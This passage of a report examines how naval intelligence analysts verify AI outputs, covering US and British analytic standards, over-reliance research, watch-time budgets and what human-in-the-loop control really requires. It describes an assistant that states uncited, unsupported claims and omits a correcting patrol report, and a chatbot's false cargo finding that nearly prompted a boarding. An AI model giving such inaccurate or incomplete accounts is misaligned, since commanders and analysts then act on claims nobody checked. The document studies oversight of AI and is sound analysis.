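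The closing sentence shows which parts came from software. Without it, someone at another headquarters might count the flag and the analyst's note as two findings, or assume that software assessed the image.

### Checking the assistant's answer

The assistant's short reply about the contact contains five claims, and the analyst has to check them one at a time.

| Claim | Record behind it | Other evidence | What to do |
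|---|---|---|---|
| A small vessel is 12 miles ahead, approaching at 24 knots | Radar track, seconds old | The drone's camera shows a boat there | Keep it and add the time |
| A patrol reported two attack boats leaving an inlet | A patrol report from 18:40, in poor light | At 21:15 a second patrol identified them as fishing boats | Correct it |
| The contact is one of those boats | None | The fishing boat's AIS track points elsewhere | Remove it |
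| Such boats carry rockets and attack in pairs | None | A reference work lists rockets but no such tactic | Remove it |
| A second vessel is probably close by | None | The drone's wider view shows no other boat | Remove it |

The 21:15 report matters most, and the assistant never cited it. An analyst who opened every citation would have found each one genuine and still forwarded a sighting that another patrol had corrected. To find an omission, the analyst has to search without the assistant, in this case by listing every report about the inlet since 18:00, newest first. Checking any database query the assistant ran also helps, because a filter such as "hostile only" is visible there and may not be in the answer.

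The remaining facts are that an unidentified small vessel was 12 miles ahead of the convoy at 02:10 and that no record connects it to the boats at the inlet.

### What US standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for how analysts across the 18 members of the US intelligence community reason and write. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, weigh plausible alternatives, and explain what makes them uncertain. Where appropriate, they must also name indicators that would change the judgment, such as the boat's turn toward the merchant ships. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

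The directive gives words of likelihood fixed meanings:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Directive 203 never mentions AI, but it applies to every analytic product, whatever tool helped write it. The assistant, a language model, wrote that a second vessel was "probably" close by. If the analyst copied that sentence into a report, a trained reader would take "probably" to mean a 55–80% chance, although nobody had estimated the probability.

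The likelihood of an event is also separate from confidence, which is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence that a boat is harmless. ODNI forbids combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, which is why the entry for track 3308 uses two sentences. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, senior readers' questions had shown that they were confused when assessments mixed the two.

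ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to document where their information came from. An analyst adds a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The note identifies who produced the information, when, and how a reader can find it. A description of the source covers factors such as its accuracy, age, possible deception, and the access or motives of the person behind it. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources corroborate each other and which conflict.

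The note should cite the most original usable source, which helps prevent double counting when several briefs have copied one patrol's report. An assistant's summary is therefore a poor source when the underlying report is available. If a model produced the finding itself, for example by detecting a boat in an image, the analyst has to cite both the image and the model.

Directive 206 doesn't mention AI either, but it covers sources that change or disappear, such as a web page, a phone call or a chat transcript. The agency must keep a record of these for at least a year. An assistant's answer seems to belong with them, since the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Saving the question, the answer, the records retrieved and the model version would let a reviewer reconstruct what the analyst saw.

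A spoken warning at 02:10 probably falls outside the directive, which covers designated types of written product sent outside the organization that made them. For urgent products within its scope, analysts can send the warning first and reissue it with full sourcing as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. This is sensible in a crisis, but a boarding team could be aboard a ship weeks before the endnotes are due. Even an urgent warning has room for one line giving the original source and its time.

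On December 2, 2024, ODNI signed Standard 206-01 for citing open-source and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it also covers generative AI and classification models. Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source intelligence work, says a citation for generative AI needs the details that affect the output, including the model's version, the wording of the prompt and any system-level instructions. For computer vision, these details include the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold. When a company resells data that others collected, the citation should also identify who created the data, where it is held and what the company changed. One example at sea is a ship-tracking service that fills gaps in AIS with estimated positions. The standard is about open sources, so it may not apply to an assistant that answers from classified reports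 and naval tracks.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, is broader and requires agencies to tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI findings, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can comply with Directives 203 and 206.

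Someone still has to define "substantially." An assistant substantially influences a report if it supplies the central finding, but not if it only corrects the spelling. It is harder to classify an assistant that chose which 20 of 400 reports the analyst read, though this arguably influenced the analyst's report more than either.

Apart from its rules on risk management, Directive 505 does not apply to free, publicly available AI that an agency uses lawfully, without modification, and on the same terms as the public. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about public shipping data might therefore have no duty under the directive to label the result. Directive 203 would still require the analyst to describe the method.

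The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency routinely puts a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around its AI-generated products, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said in remarks reported by Breaking Defense. He said no humans take part in making or sending them. A border suits a product made entirely by machine, but it would have helped less with the cargo ship report, in which a human and a chatbot both had a part. Readers of a report like that need labels on individual sentences.

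### The British approach

Britain has similar analytic standards, which grew out of inquiries into the intelligence failures before the Iraq war. British analysts express likelihood on a scale called the Probability Yardstick and add a separate confidence rating. In a research report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), Hughes and colleagues considered what should change when AI has contributed. The report has official backing, with a foreword by the heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee, but it only recommends that the government write guidance.

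The researchers interviewed analysts and officials and held focus groups, with 30 participants in all. They then gave 16 senior officials a simulated crisis about election security, with invented outputs from an AI classifier. The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence, and wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. On a watch, it would likewise be sound to accept "a boat is here" more readily than "it is about to attack".

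The exercise also showed that technical detail can cause problems. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and shut others out of parts of it. One person who was shut out said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the main assessment readable for anyone and making details of the system's performance available to those who ask.

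The proposed guidance would give analysts standard terms for AI's limitations and set a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI contributed. It would not require a label on every use, partly because a detailed description of a tool can lead readers to give it too much weight. Participants generally thought analysts need only state in a final product that AI was involved, because analysts are responsible for accounting for error rates. This approach requires less disclosure in the text than the American citation standard and relies much more on the analyst's judgment.

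Hughes and colleagues suggest reducing the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combining them into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would feed into the usual British terms. One rating is easy to use, but like an overall calibration score, it can mask poor results on vessels that are trying to hide, so analysts should still be able to see the underlying figures.

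The study covers ministers and senior officials and excludes tactical decisions, so applying it to a watch floor is an extrapolation. A minister can get an expert briefing before a meeting, but an officer with a contact 20 minutes away can't, so somebody has to do the briefing before the watch begins.

### Measures that help people catch errors

Analysts need rules for what to check, but they also need displays and training that make them likely to check it. One well-known measure is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavor. Some chose first and then saw a simulated AI's advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the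 advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so choosing software by user preference may favor designs that lead to more over-reliance.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a later study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool, found a drawback to answering first. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people stick to it, so an analyst who decides first should treat a disagreement with the software as a reason to check a second sensor.

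Forming a judgment before seeing the software's output works better for checking an assistant's answer or a satellite image than for checking a flag. An analyst who looks at a flagged contact already knows the software's result.

The Navy began its own work on displays after the Vincennes incident, in a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype for officers who had to judge whether an aircraft was a threat. One panel listed the evidence for a threat, the evidence against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to explain away the contrary evidence. On the Vincennes, the panel would have listed the aircraft's climb as evidence against a threat.

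Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins (1996), in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness*, tested the prototype with experienced officers in simulated air-defense scenarios. Officers using it identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive action against imminent threats, and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. But the prototype had several other new displays, so these results can't be attributed to the list of evidence alone.

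In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced Navy users monitored a crowded airspace while software dimmed the aircraft it rated as less threatening. They responded to threats 25% faster than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 preferred the new one. They also spot-checked the dimmed aircraft, and the dimming had little effect on which ones they judged to be threats. Dimming aircraft is safer than hiding them because a hostile contact that the software underrates stays on the screen. The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep up the spot checks after months of quiet watches.

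*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. A line on the map showing the radar positions behind a flag would probably work the same way.

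Confidence displays work best when the number changes with the situation. In a flight simulator, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots an aid for handling ice on the aircraft (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*). Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to change their response when its advice was failing. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI without improving their decisions. If an analyst knows nothing the software doesn't, a score of 0.6 gives them reason to doubt its answer but doesn't help them find a better one. All of this assumes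 the scores are calibrated.

Planting errors in training makes people check more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told about them, though still not completely. To train analysts to check an assistant, an instructor could use a training copy of the picture, adding an outdated position and a citation that doesn't support its sentence, and leaving out a correction.

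Planted errors can also measure how well a team checks, but only if there are enough of them. If an analyst catches 8 out of 10, the analyst's true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%, so a fleet would have to pool results over months. Becker and colleagues' work with test targets suggests that people mainly get better at finding the kinds of error they have practiced on, so the instructor should keep changing the kinds of error planted.

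The case for practicing without the system depends mostly on evidence that skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their handling of the controls had held up fairly well, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. The result for mental tasks is more relevant to analysts, because nearly all of their work is mental.

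In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of these in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

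In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick argues that ships need manual fallbacks and training without AI. (The XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second in command.) He cites satellite navigation, which eroded the fleet's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation. He wants watch teams to ask what data drove a recommendation, how uncertain it is and what the analysis left out. Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner and has worked on putting AI aboard ships, which gives some weight to his argument for being able to do without it. He offers no data on how much practice is enough, and neither do the pilot and colonoscopy studies.

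### A time budget for one watch

The analyst has to fit all these checks into an eight-hour watch, or 480 minutes. The looser detector in the strait raises about 49 flags. Spending ten minutes on each would take 490 minutes, which is longer than the watch and leaves no time for the commander's questions. Hughes and colleagues make the general point that manual corroboration can use up all the time that AI saves.

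A two-stage plan fits. The analyst spends 2 minutes on every flag and another 15 on the 12 that could change a decision:

(49 × 2) + (12 × 15) = 98 + 180 = 278 minutes

That leaves 202 minutes for everything else. A flag could change a decision if the commander would act differently depending on whether it was right.

In two minutes the analyst can see which rule raised the flag, how old the data are and whether the contact could reach the convoy. Nearly all of that comes from the track, so the analyst can use it to sort flags but not to verify them. The other 37 flags should stay on record as "not checked", because a later reader could easily assume that somebody had cleared them if they were left unmarked.

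The main risk is that the analyst sets aside a hostile contact after the quick look, perhaps because it is broadcasting a harmless name or is too far away to seem urgent. Nine of the 49 flags are on hostile contacts. If the quick look passes 90% of these on for a full check, about eight get one. If it passes on 70%, about six do, which is fewer than the seven that the stricter threshold would catch. That threshold would produce 11 flags, and the analyst could fully check all of them in 165 minutes. A fleet can estimate how many hostile contacts the quick look misses by fully checking a random sample of the flags that analysts set aside.

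Flags arrive about ten minutes apart on average over the watch, but five could easily come at once as the convoy enters the narrowest water. Checking each for two minutes would take ten minutes, half the time the analyst has for a contact like the one at 02:10. After a 15-minute check, that contact would be three miles away. The analyst should therefore check contacts in order of how soon they could reach the convoy, and a second analyst is most useful during the passage.

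Checking the assistant's answers also takes time, so the analyst should reserve the claim-by-claim check for answers that will go to other people or affect what a ship does. This works only if the analyst has the authority to hold back an unchecked answer.

None of the checks so far cover the 1,951 contacts without a flag, one of which is hostile. Checking ten of them at random, at five minutes each, adds 50 minutes and brings the total to 328 minutes. A sample this small won't protect tonight's convoy, but over many watches analysts can use these checks to learn what the detector tends to miss. Even after 100 watches, 1,000 checks that found no hostile contacts would still be consistent with as many as six missed hostile contacts per watch.

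The sample is far more useful if the analyst draws it from a smaller group. Suppose 60 of the unflagged contacts could reach the convoy within half an hour, and the hostile one is among them. Ten random checks in that group have a one-in-six chance of including it. The analyst could take eight checks from the group and two from the other contacts, because an attacker may also know which contacts the fleet considers close enough to matter. Each check has to use a source other than the track, such as a camera, a radio call or another ship's radar, or it will probably miss a merged track.

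## What it takes for a human to be in the loop

The checks on the watch help only if the analyst can stop a wrong output before anyone acts on it. Officials often call this having a human in the loop, but an analyst can formally have that role and still stop almost no wrong outputs.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a system's output has no effect until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the output takes effect unless a person intervenes, and out of the loop when it takes effect before anyone can intervene.

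"In the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's relation to one output, so an analyst can be in all three positions during one watch. The analyst is in the loop when the assistant's draft stays on their screen until they send it. The analyst is on the loop when software labels a track "suspect" on every headquarters' screen at once and lets the analyst change the label later. If the tracker merges an attack boat with a ferry and the display doesn't show this, the analyst is out of the loop for that error, even while looking at the ferry.

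People also confuse terms when discussing weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, they routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" weapons with "operator-supervised" ones, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use these weapons.

An analyst can be in the loop without influencing what the commander receives. If software drafts 100 reports in a week, 10 of them wrong, and an analyst with a few seconds for each approves them all, the commander receives the same 100 reports, errors included, that the software would have sent by itself. The log would still record 100 human approvals.

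The software also influences the result before the analyst sees anything, because it selects which contacts to write about and in what order. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that such a system's ranking and framing narrow people's judgment even though they keep formal authority.

### The argument for human control

The usual case for relying on human approval has three premises and a conclusion:

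1. A person approves each output.
2. The person can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
3. The person has the time and authority to refuse.
4. Therefore, the person controls the result.

A weakness in any premise reduces the share of errors that the person stops:

share of wrong outputs stopped = a × d × s

If a person sees 70% of wrong outputs before they take effect, recognizes half of those as wrong, and manages to stop 80% of the errors they recognize, they stop 28% of all wrong outputs. The other 72% get through, even though none of the three rates is terrible.

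On a watch, people often don't approve each machine output, although the idea of a human in the loop assumes that they do. Automatic labels can appear on the shared picture without approval, and a Navy admiral has said that machines in the maritime operations centers already exchange data directly to run sequences of events. When a detector doesn't flag a contact, nobody approves that result either.

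Keeping a human in the loop assumes that the analyst can tell correct machine output from incorrect output. Experiments on over-reliance give mixed support for this assumption, and skill alone can't make it true. An analyst who knows merchant shipping well still can't recognize a false claim about a cargo without seeing the manifest. Certifying analysts as competent reviewers is therefore a mistake without also checking which records they can open during a watch.

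An analyst in the loop needs both the time and the authority to refuse, and may have one without the other. Authority also depends on the consequences of refusing. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a Pentagon release about a memorandum on counter-drone systems. Under the memorandum, officials who deny a request to use such a system must document their reasons and send them to a joint task force, and approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. If an authority doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office.

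That memorandum is mainly about getting equipment into use and doesn't change the procedures for operating it, so it sets no rule for an intelligence watch. Asking analysts to explain their refusals can also prevent lazy ones. But if they had to justify each refusal in writing and could approve with one click, many would probably approve doubtful cases.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A person who can only approve or refuse the system's proposals doesn't control what it proposes. In the strait, the narrow query about hostile vessels returned two ships, both correctly labeled. An analyst could rightly approve both and still leave the commander unaware of the unknown contact 12 miles ahead of the convoy.

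The person would control whether a wrong output or an omission influences the commander if these conditions held:

- The output reaches nobody else as established fact before a person approves it, and nobody alters it afterward without a new approval.
- The person can consult evidence that doesn't depend on the output, and has shown in tests that they reject most wrong outputs and accept most right ones.
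- There is enough time for the check, and the commander has decided in advance what happens when there isn't.
- A refusal stands unless a named superior overrules it on the record, and refusing costs the analyst no more than approving.
- The person can search for what the system left out and add it.
- The recipient can see which claims came from software and what someone did to check them.

Few watches could meet these conditions for every output. Even when a watch meets them, some errors will remain, because an enemy can deceive every available sensor. A fleet can reasonably require them only for outputs that could lead to the use of force, a boarding or a dangerous change of course.

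### An analyst with thirty seconds

In thirty seconds, an analyst can read which rule raised a flag and how old the track is, but can't get an image from a drone. The track supports the claim that radar shows a fast contact ahead, but it doesn't show whether the contact is hostile, so the analyst is usefully in the loop only for the first claim. The analyst can approve that claim at once and forward the claim of hostility marked as unverified.

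The source of the limit also matters. The contact ahead of the convoy closes by only 0.3 miles in thirty seconds, so there is time for a longer check. At thirty seconds each, the 49 flags on that watch would take less than 25 minutes in total, about 5% of the shift. If an analyst never gets more than thirty seconds for a flag, the cause is probably other duties or a staff rule, and a commander can change both.

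An incoming missile is different because the time to respond really is limited. Human judgment then has to come earlier, when the commander decides what the system may do without approval and in which area. The person on watch is more accurately described as on the loop, or out of the loop if the engagement ends before anyone could react.

### An analyst who sees only the assistant's summary

An analyst might have an hour and full authority to refuse, but only the assistant's summary to read. Suppose the summary says that two attack boats left an inlet, but omits a later patrol that identified them as fishing boats. The extra time makes little difference, because the analyst can correct the summary's grammar and notice contradictions but has no way to discover the missing patrol.

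Links to the underlying reports would help the analyst check the claims in the summary, and a separate search would help find what it omits. Neither works if the analyst lacks permission to read the records. In that case, somebody with access has to check the summary, and the analyst's approval should cover only the wording. Otherwise the next reader will probably assume the analyst saw the evidence.

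### A commander who does not know that AI wrote the report

A commander who orders a boarding is in the loop for the boarding, because it doesn't happen without the order. The commander may also have plenty of time and complete authority to refuse, but has no reason to ask how the staff reached the central claim.

This is roughly what happened with the Chinese cargo ship, if the published account is right. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials discovered AI's part in the report only shortly before the planned operation. An analyst had approved the report by sending it, and commanders then approved the preparations, so humans made at least two decisions before anyone examined the claim.

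A general label such as "AI assisted" would have helped, but it will become less useful as AI contributes to nearly every report. A commander needs to know that a chatbot identified the cargo and that nobody has compared its answer with the manifest. The commander can then ask for the comparison, or accept the risk and order the boarding. Commanders can control a decision without repeating their analysts' work, as long as they know which parts of the work their analysts have done.

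### What current rules cover

The best-known American rule on human judgment is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

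The directive's word "appropriate" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 edition, notes that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. This overstates the requirement, because the directive is about weapons and requires that people be able to exercise judgment, which a commander can do well before a particular shot.

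Most intelligence software therefore appears to fall outside the directive. A flag generated inside a warship's combat system might count as a semi-autonomous function of a weapon system. The same flag on a headquarters map and a chatbot's report about a cargo probably don't count, although either could start a process that ends in an attack.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs only on a server. This is sensible, since a missile directed by such software is no more under human control than one that selects its own target. But the paper also proposes to cover "any agent" in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that broader wording, an assistant that summarizes patrol reports might count as a weapon.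 Intelligence software needs rules, but a weapons review is a poor fit for a tool that mostly answers questions about civilian vessels.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by September 3, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or restricted commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

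The White House memorandum requires AI across the national security agencies, not just AI in weapons, to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition, which doesn't require a human to approve an output before it takes effect.

The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance. Under that guidance, agencies had to warn readers when they circulated intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. The new memorandum called for a replacement policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, so an equivalent rule may exist but not be public.

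Two strategies from 2026 mainly push for faster adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy aims to make AI tools available throughout the department and remove bureaucratic barriers, according to Hindustan Times. He also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If suppliers can't impose their own limits, restrictions on use depend more on the law and the department's internal rules.

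The Navy announced its own strategy in July, saying it will "push risk determinations to the lowest level" (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the targets for the end of December 2026 include at least five new AI capabilities and an authoritative registry of Navy AI products. The registry could help investigators trace a false claim to the system that produced it. Neither the Navy's account nor MeriTalk's describes a standard for approving AI-generated intelligence.

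British and NATO policies have broader scope but leave more to interpretation. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles apply to defense AI in general, not only weapons. They call for clear human responsibility and for the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system's outputs. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, include clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both sets of principles cover an intelligence assistant, but a staff could formally comply while giving an analyst only thirty seconds to review each answer.

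Sourcing and disclosure directives for US intelligence agencies cover much of what a reader of AI-generated intelligence needs to know, but officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking it. A source familiar with military policies said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

The Pentagon has been more explicit about computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since September 8, 2026, that treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Much of this could apply to intelligence. An AI-generated claim would be treated as unverified and could not support a boarding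 until a person had checked it.

The Department of Homeland Security's policy prohibits arrests, searches and certain penalties based *solely* on AI output, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The word "solely" matters because an official who approves an output without checking it might claim that the decision no longer rests on AI alone. A 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive the prohibition where law and government-wide policy permit.

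### Delay and formal approval

Navy leaders have a serious argument against slow review. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao calls speed "the decisive variable" in the foreword to the new strategy. A correct warning is useless if it arrives after an attack, and an enemy who reviews less may act first. CSIS, arguing for automation, adds that people can't keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in a war between large numbers of drones. It calls indefinite caution "not a neutral posture" because a rival gains experience while the United States deliberates.

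The evidence for Russia's lead is less clear. CSIS writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone. But the general point about delay doesn't depend on Russia, as the attack on the Stark showed.

Whether to check first depends on the output and on the action that follows from it. Checking is better when:

p × c × H > (1 − p) × D

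Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, H is the harm from acting on a wrong output, and D is the harm from acting late on a correct one. For simplicity, we assume the check never rejects a correct output.

At the looser threshold in the strait, 40 of the 49 flags are false, so p is about 0.82. If the check catches 80% of the false flags, it is worthwhile unless the harm from delay (D) is more than about 3.6 times the harm from acting on a false report (H). For an assistant that is right 99% of the time, the same check is worthwhile only if H is more than about 124 times D. Navy leaders are therefore right that reviewing every routine answer from a good assistant can do more harm than good. But boarding a Chinese ship on a false report might well be more than 124 times as harmful as waiting an hour, particularly while the ship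 is still in transit.

As in the invented watch example, a warning can go out before the check is complete because, unlike firing, it does little harm if it is wrong and is easy to reverse. The need for speed justifies sending the warning early, but not describing the contact as hostile.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend", AP reports. So at least one senior officer who expects much more automation does not think speed alone is enough to justify it.

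Critics who call human approval a formality also have a good case. As Annett and Giordano describe it, people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, and the pace of operations leaves them less time to reflect. Designers and the officials who authorize the system increasingly make the important choices. Approval may even make matters worse by leading readers to believe that someone checked a report when no one did.

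Annett and Giordano call these effects on people "measurable", but their essay includes no measurements. Their description fits the cargo case until the late review, when officials did examine the report and stop the operation. "Approval is a formality" is better treated as a claim that a fleet can test by planting errors, first under normal conditions and then with more time or better access to records. If the analysts still approve nearly all of the errors, the claim is true of that watch.

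### Training analysts as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating people who work with opaque AI as handlers, much like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Wood calls a system opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow its reasoning. A dog's handler can't explain what happens in its brain either, but has worked with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

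Wood's main claim is that this kind of trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A pet's owner may trust the animal more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why it behaves as it does. Explanations can still help a handler who already knows the system, but they can also create a false sense of security.

The proposal covers the whole life of a system. Future handlers would be present while it trains, learn what data it uses and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions allow its use, and could halt a strike even after an officer had ordered them to use the system. Afterward, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. Wood assumes throughout that the system is already predictable enough to use lawfully.

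For a naval intelligence watch, the most useful part is probably the attempt to break the system. An analyst who has seen an assistant turn a leading question into a false threat assessment knows to avoid leading questions. The power to halt is also valuable because it would give the analyst real authority to refuse.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A fault in networked AI can spread to many platforms at once, while a dog's mistake is usually local. AI also fails for different reasons, such as poisoned data or electronic interference, so handlers have to watch for different signs. Another risk is that people become attached to the machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot.

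Language models make the comparison with dog handlers even harder to draw. When the Navy buys a commercial model that has already been trained, its analysts can't take part in that training, although they could join later testing. The Pentagon has also replaced the models in its systems within months, and because a new model doesn't work exactly like the old one, as the same dog would, each replacement may make some of an analyst's experience obsolete. A dog handler also sees almost at once whether the dog obeyed, while an analyst may never learn what a ship was carrying.

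Without that feedback, long experience can produce confidence without skill. Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and reports no trial of it. A navy could test it by training some analysts as handlers, then comparing how often they and other analysts accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The handlers' "gut feelings" should be given more weight only if the handlers do better.

Handlers would also need time to train, but the Navy has been shortening some courses. Taylor reports that it cut 13 weeks from certain training in electronic warfare and communications. The command responsible also planned an applied AI master's program with the Naval Postgraduate School. The program may produce good specialists, but the analyst on watch is the one who needs the kind of familiarity Wood describes.

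### Who answers for an error

Under Wood's approach, the handler is responsible for what the AI does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for the dog. This avoids a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and nobody seems answerable for it. But a navy could call analysts "handlers" without giving them the training, time or authority that Wood has in mind. The analysts would then take the blame for errors they had no real chance to prevent.

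A fairer rule is that people answer for what they could have foreseen and prevented in their own role:

| Person | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which claims to send and how to describe them | Sending a claim as checked when it wasn't, or hiding that AI supplied it |
| Commander | Staffing, flag thresholds, deadlines and the decision to act | Leaving analysts no time to check, or acting without asking for the basis of a grave claim |
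| Developer | The model, the display and the evidence about performance | Known faults, exaggerated accuracy and changes made without notice |
| Purchaser | The choice of system, the contract and the acceptance tests | Buying a system without testing it on the fleet's own data, or without requiring usable records |

These responsibilities don't have to add up to 100%. A commander remains answerable for how the command works even when an analyst is also at fault, and an analyst's carelessness doesn't excuse a supplier that concealed a defect.

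In the cargo case, the analyst would answer for sending a chatbot's finding as an ordinary intelligence report without checking the available manifest. The commanders' share of the responsibility depends on how much time they had and whether the report gave them any reason to doubt it. The developer's and purchaser's shares are harder to judge because the public doesn't know which chatbot the analyst used. If it was an approved government system, the purchaser should be able to show how often it made such errors in testing. If it was an unapproved product, more responsibility falls on the analyst and on whoever was supposed to prevent its use.

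The current US policy, a White House memorandum, holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, privacy, surveillance and ideological bias, not the accuracy of a ship's identification. Suppliers can lose their contracts after a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, which include reliability, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Under these rules, one serious error may therefore have no consequences for the supplier, while the analyst who approved it could be disciplined immediately.

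The Navy's plan to move risk decisions to lower levels could also give local officers part of the job of a buyer in Washington, since they would decide whether an assistant is safe enough for the watch. This can work well, because they know how their staff will use the tool. But they can fairly be held responsible for the choice only if they have the test results and the authority to reject the tool.

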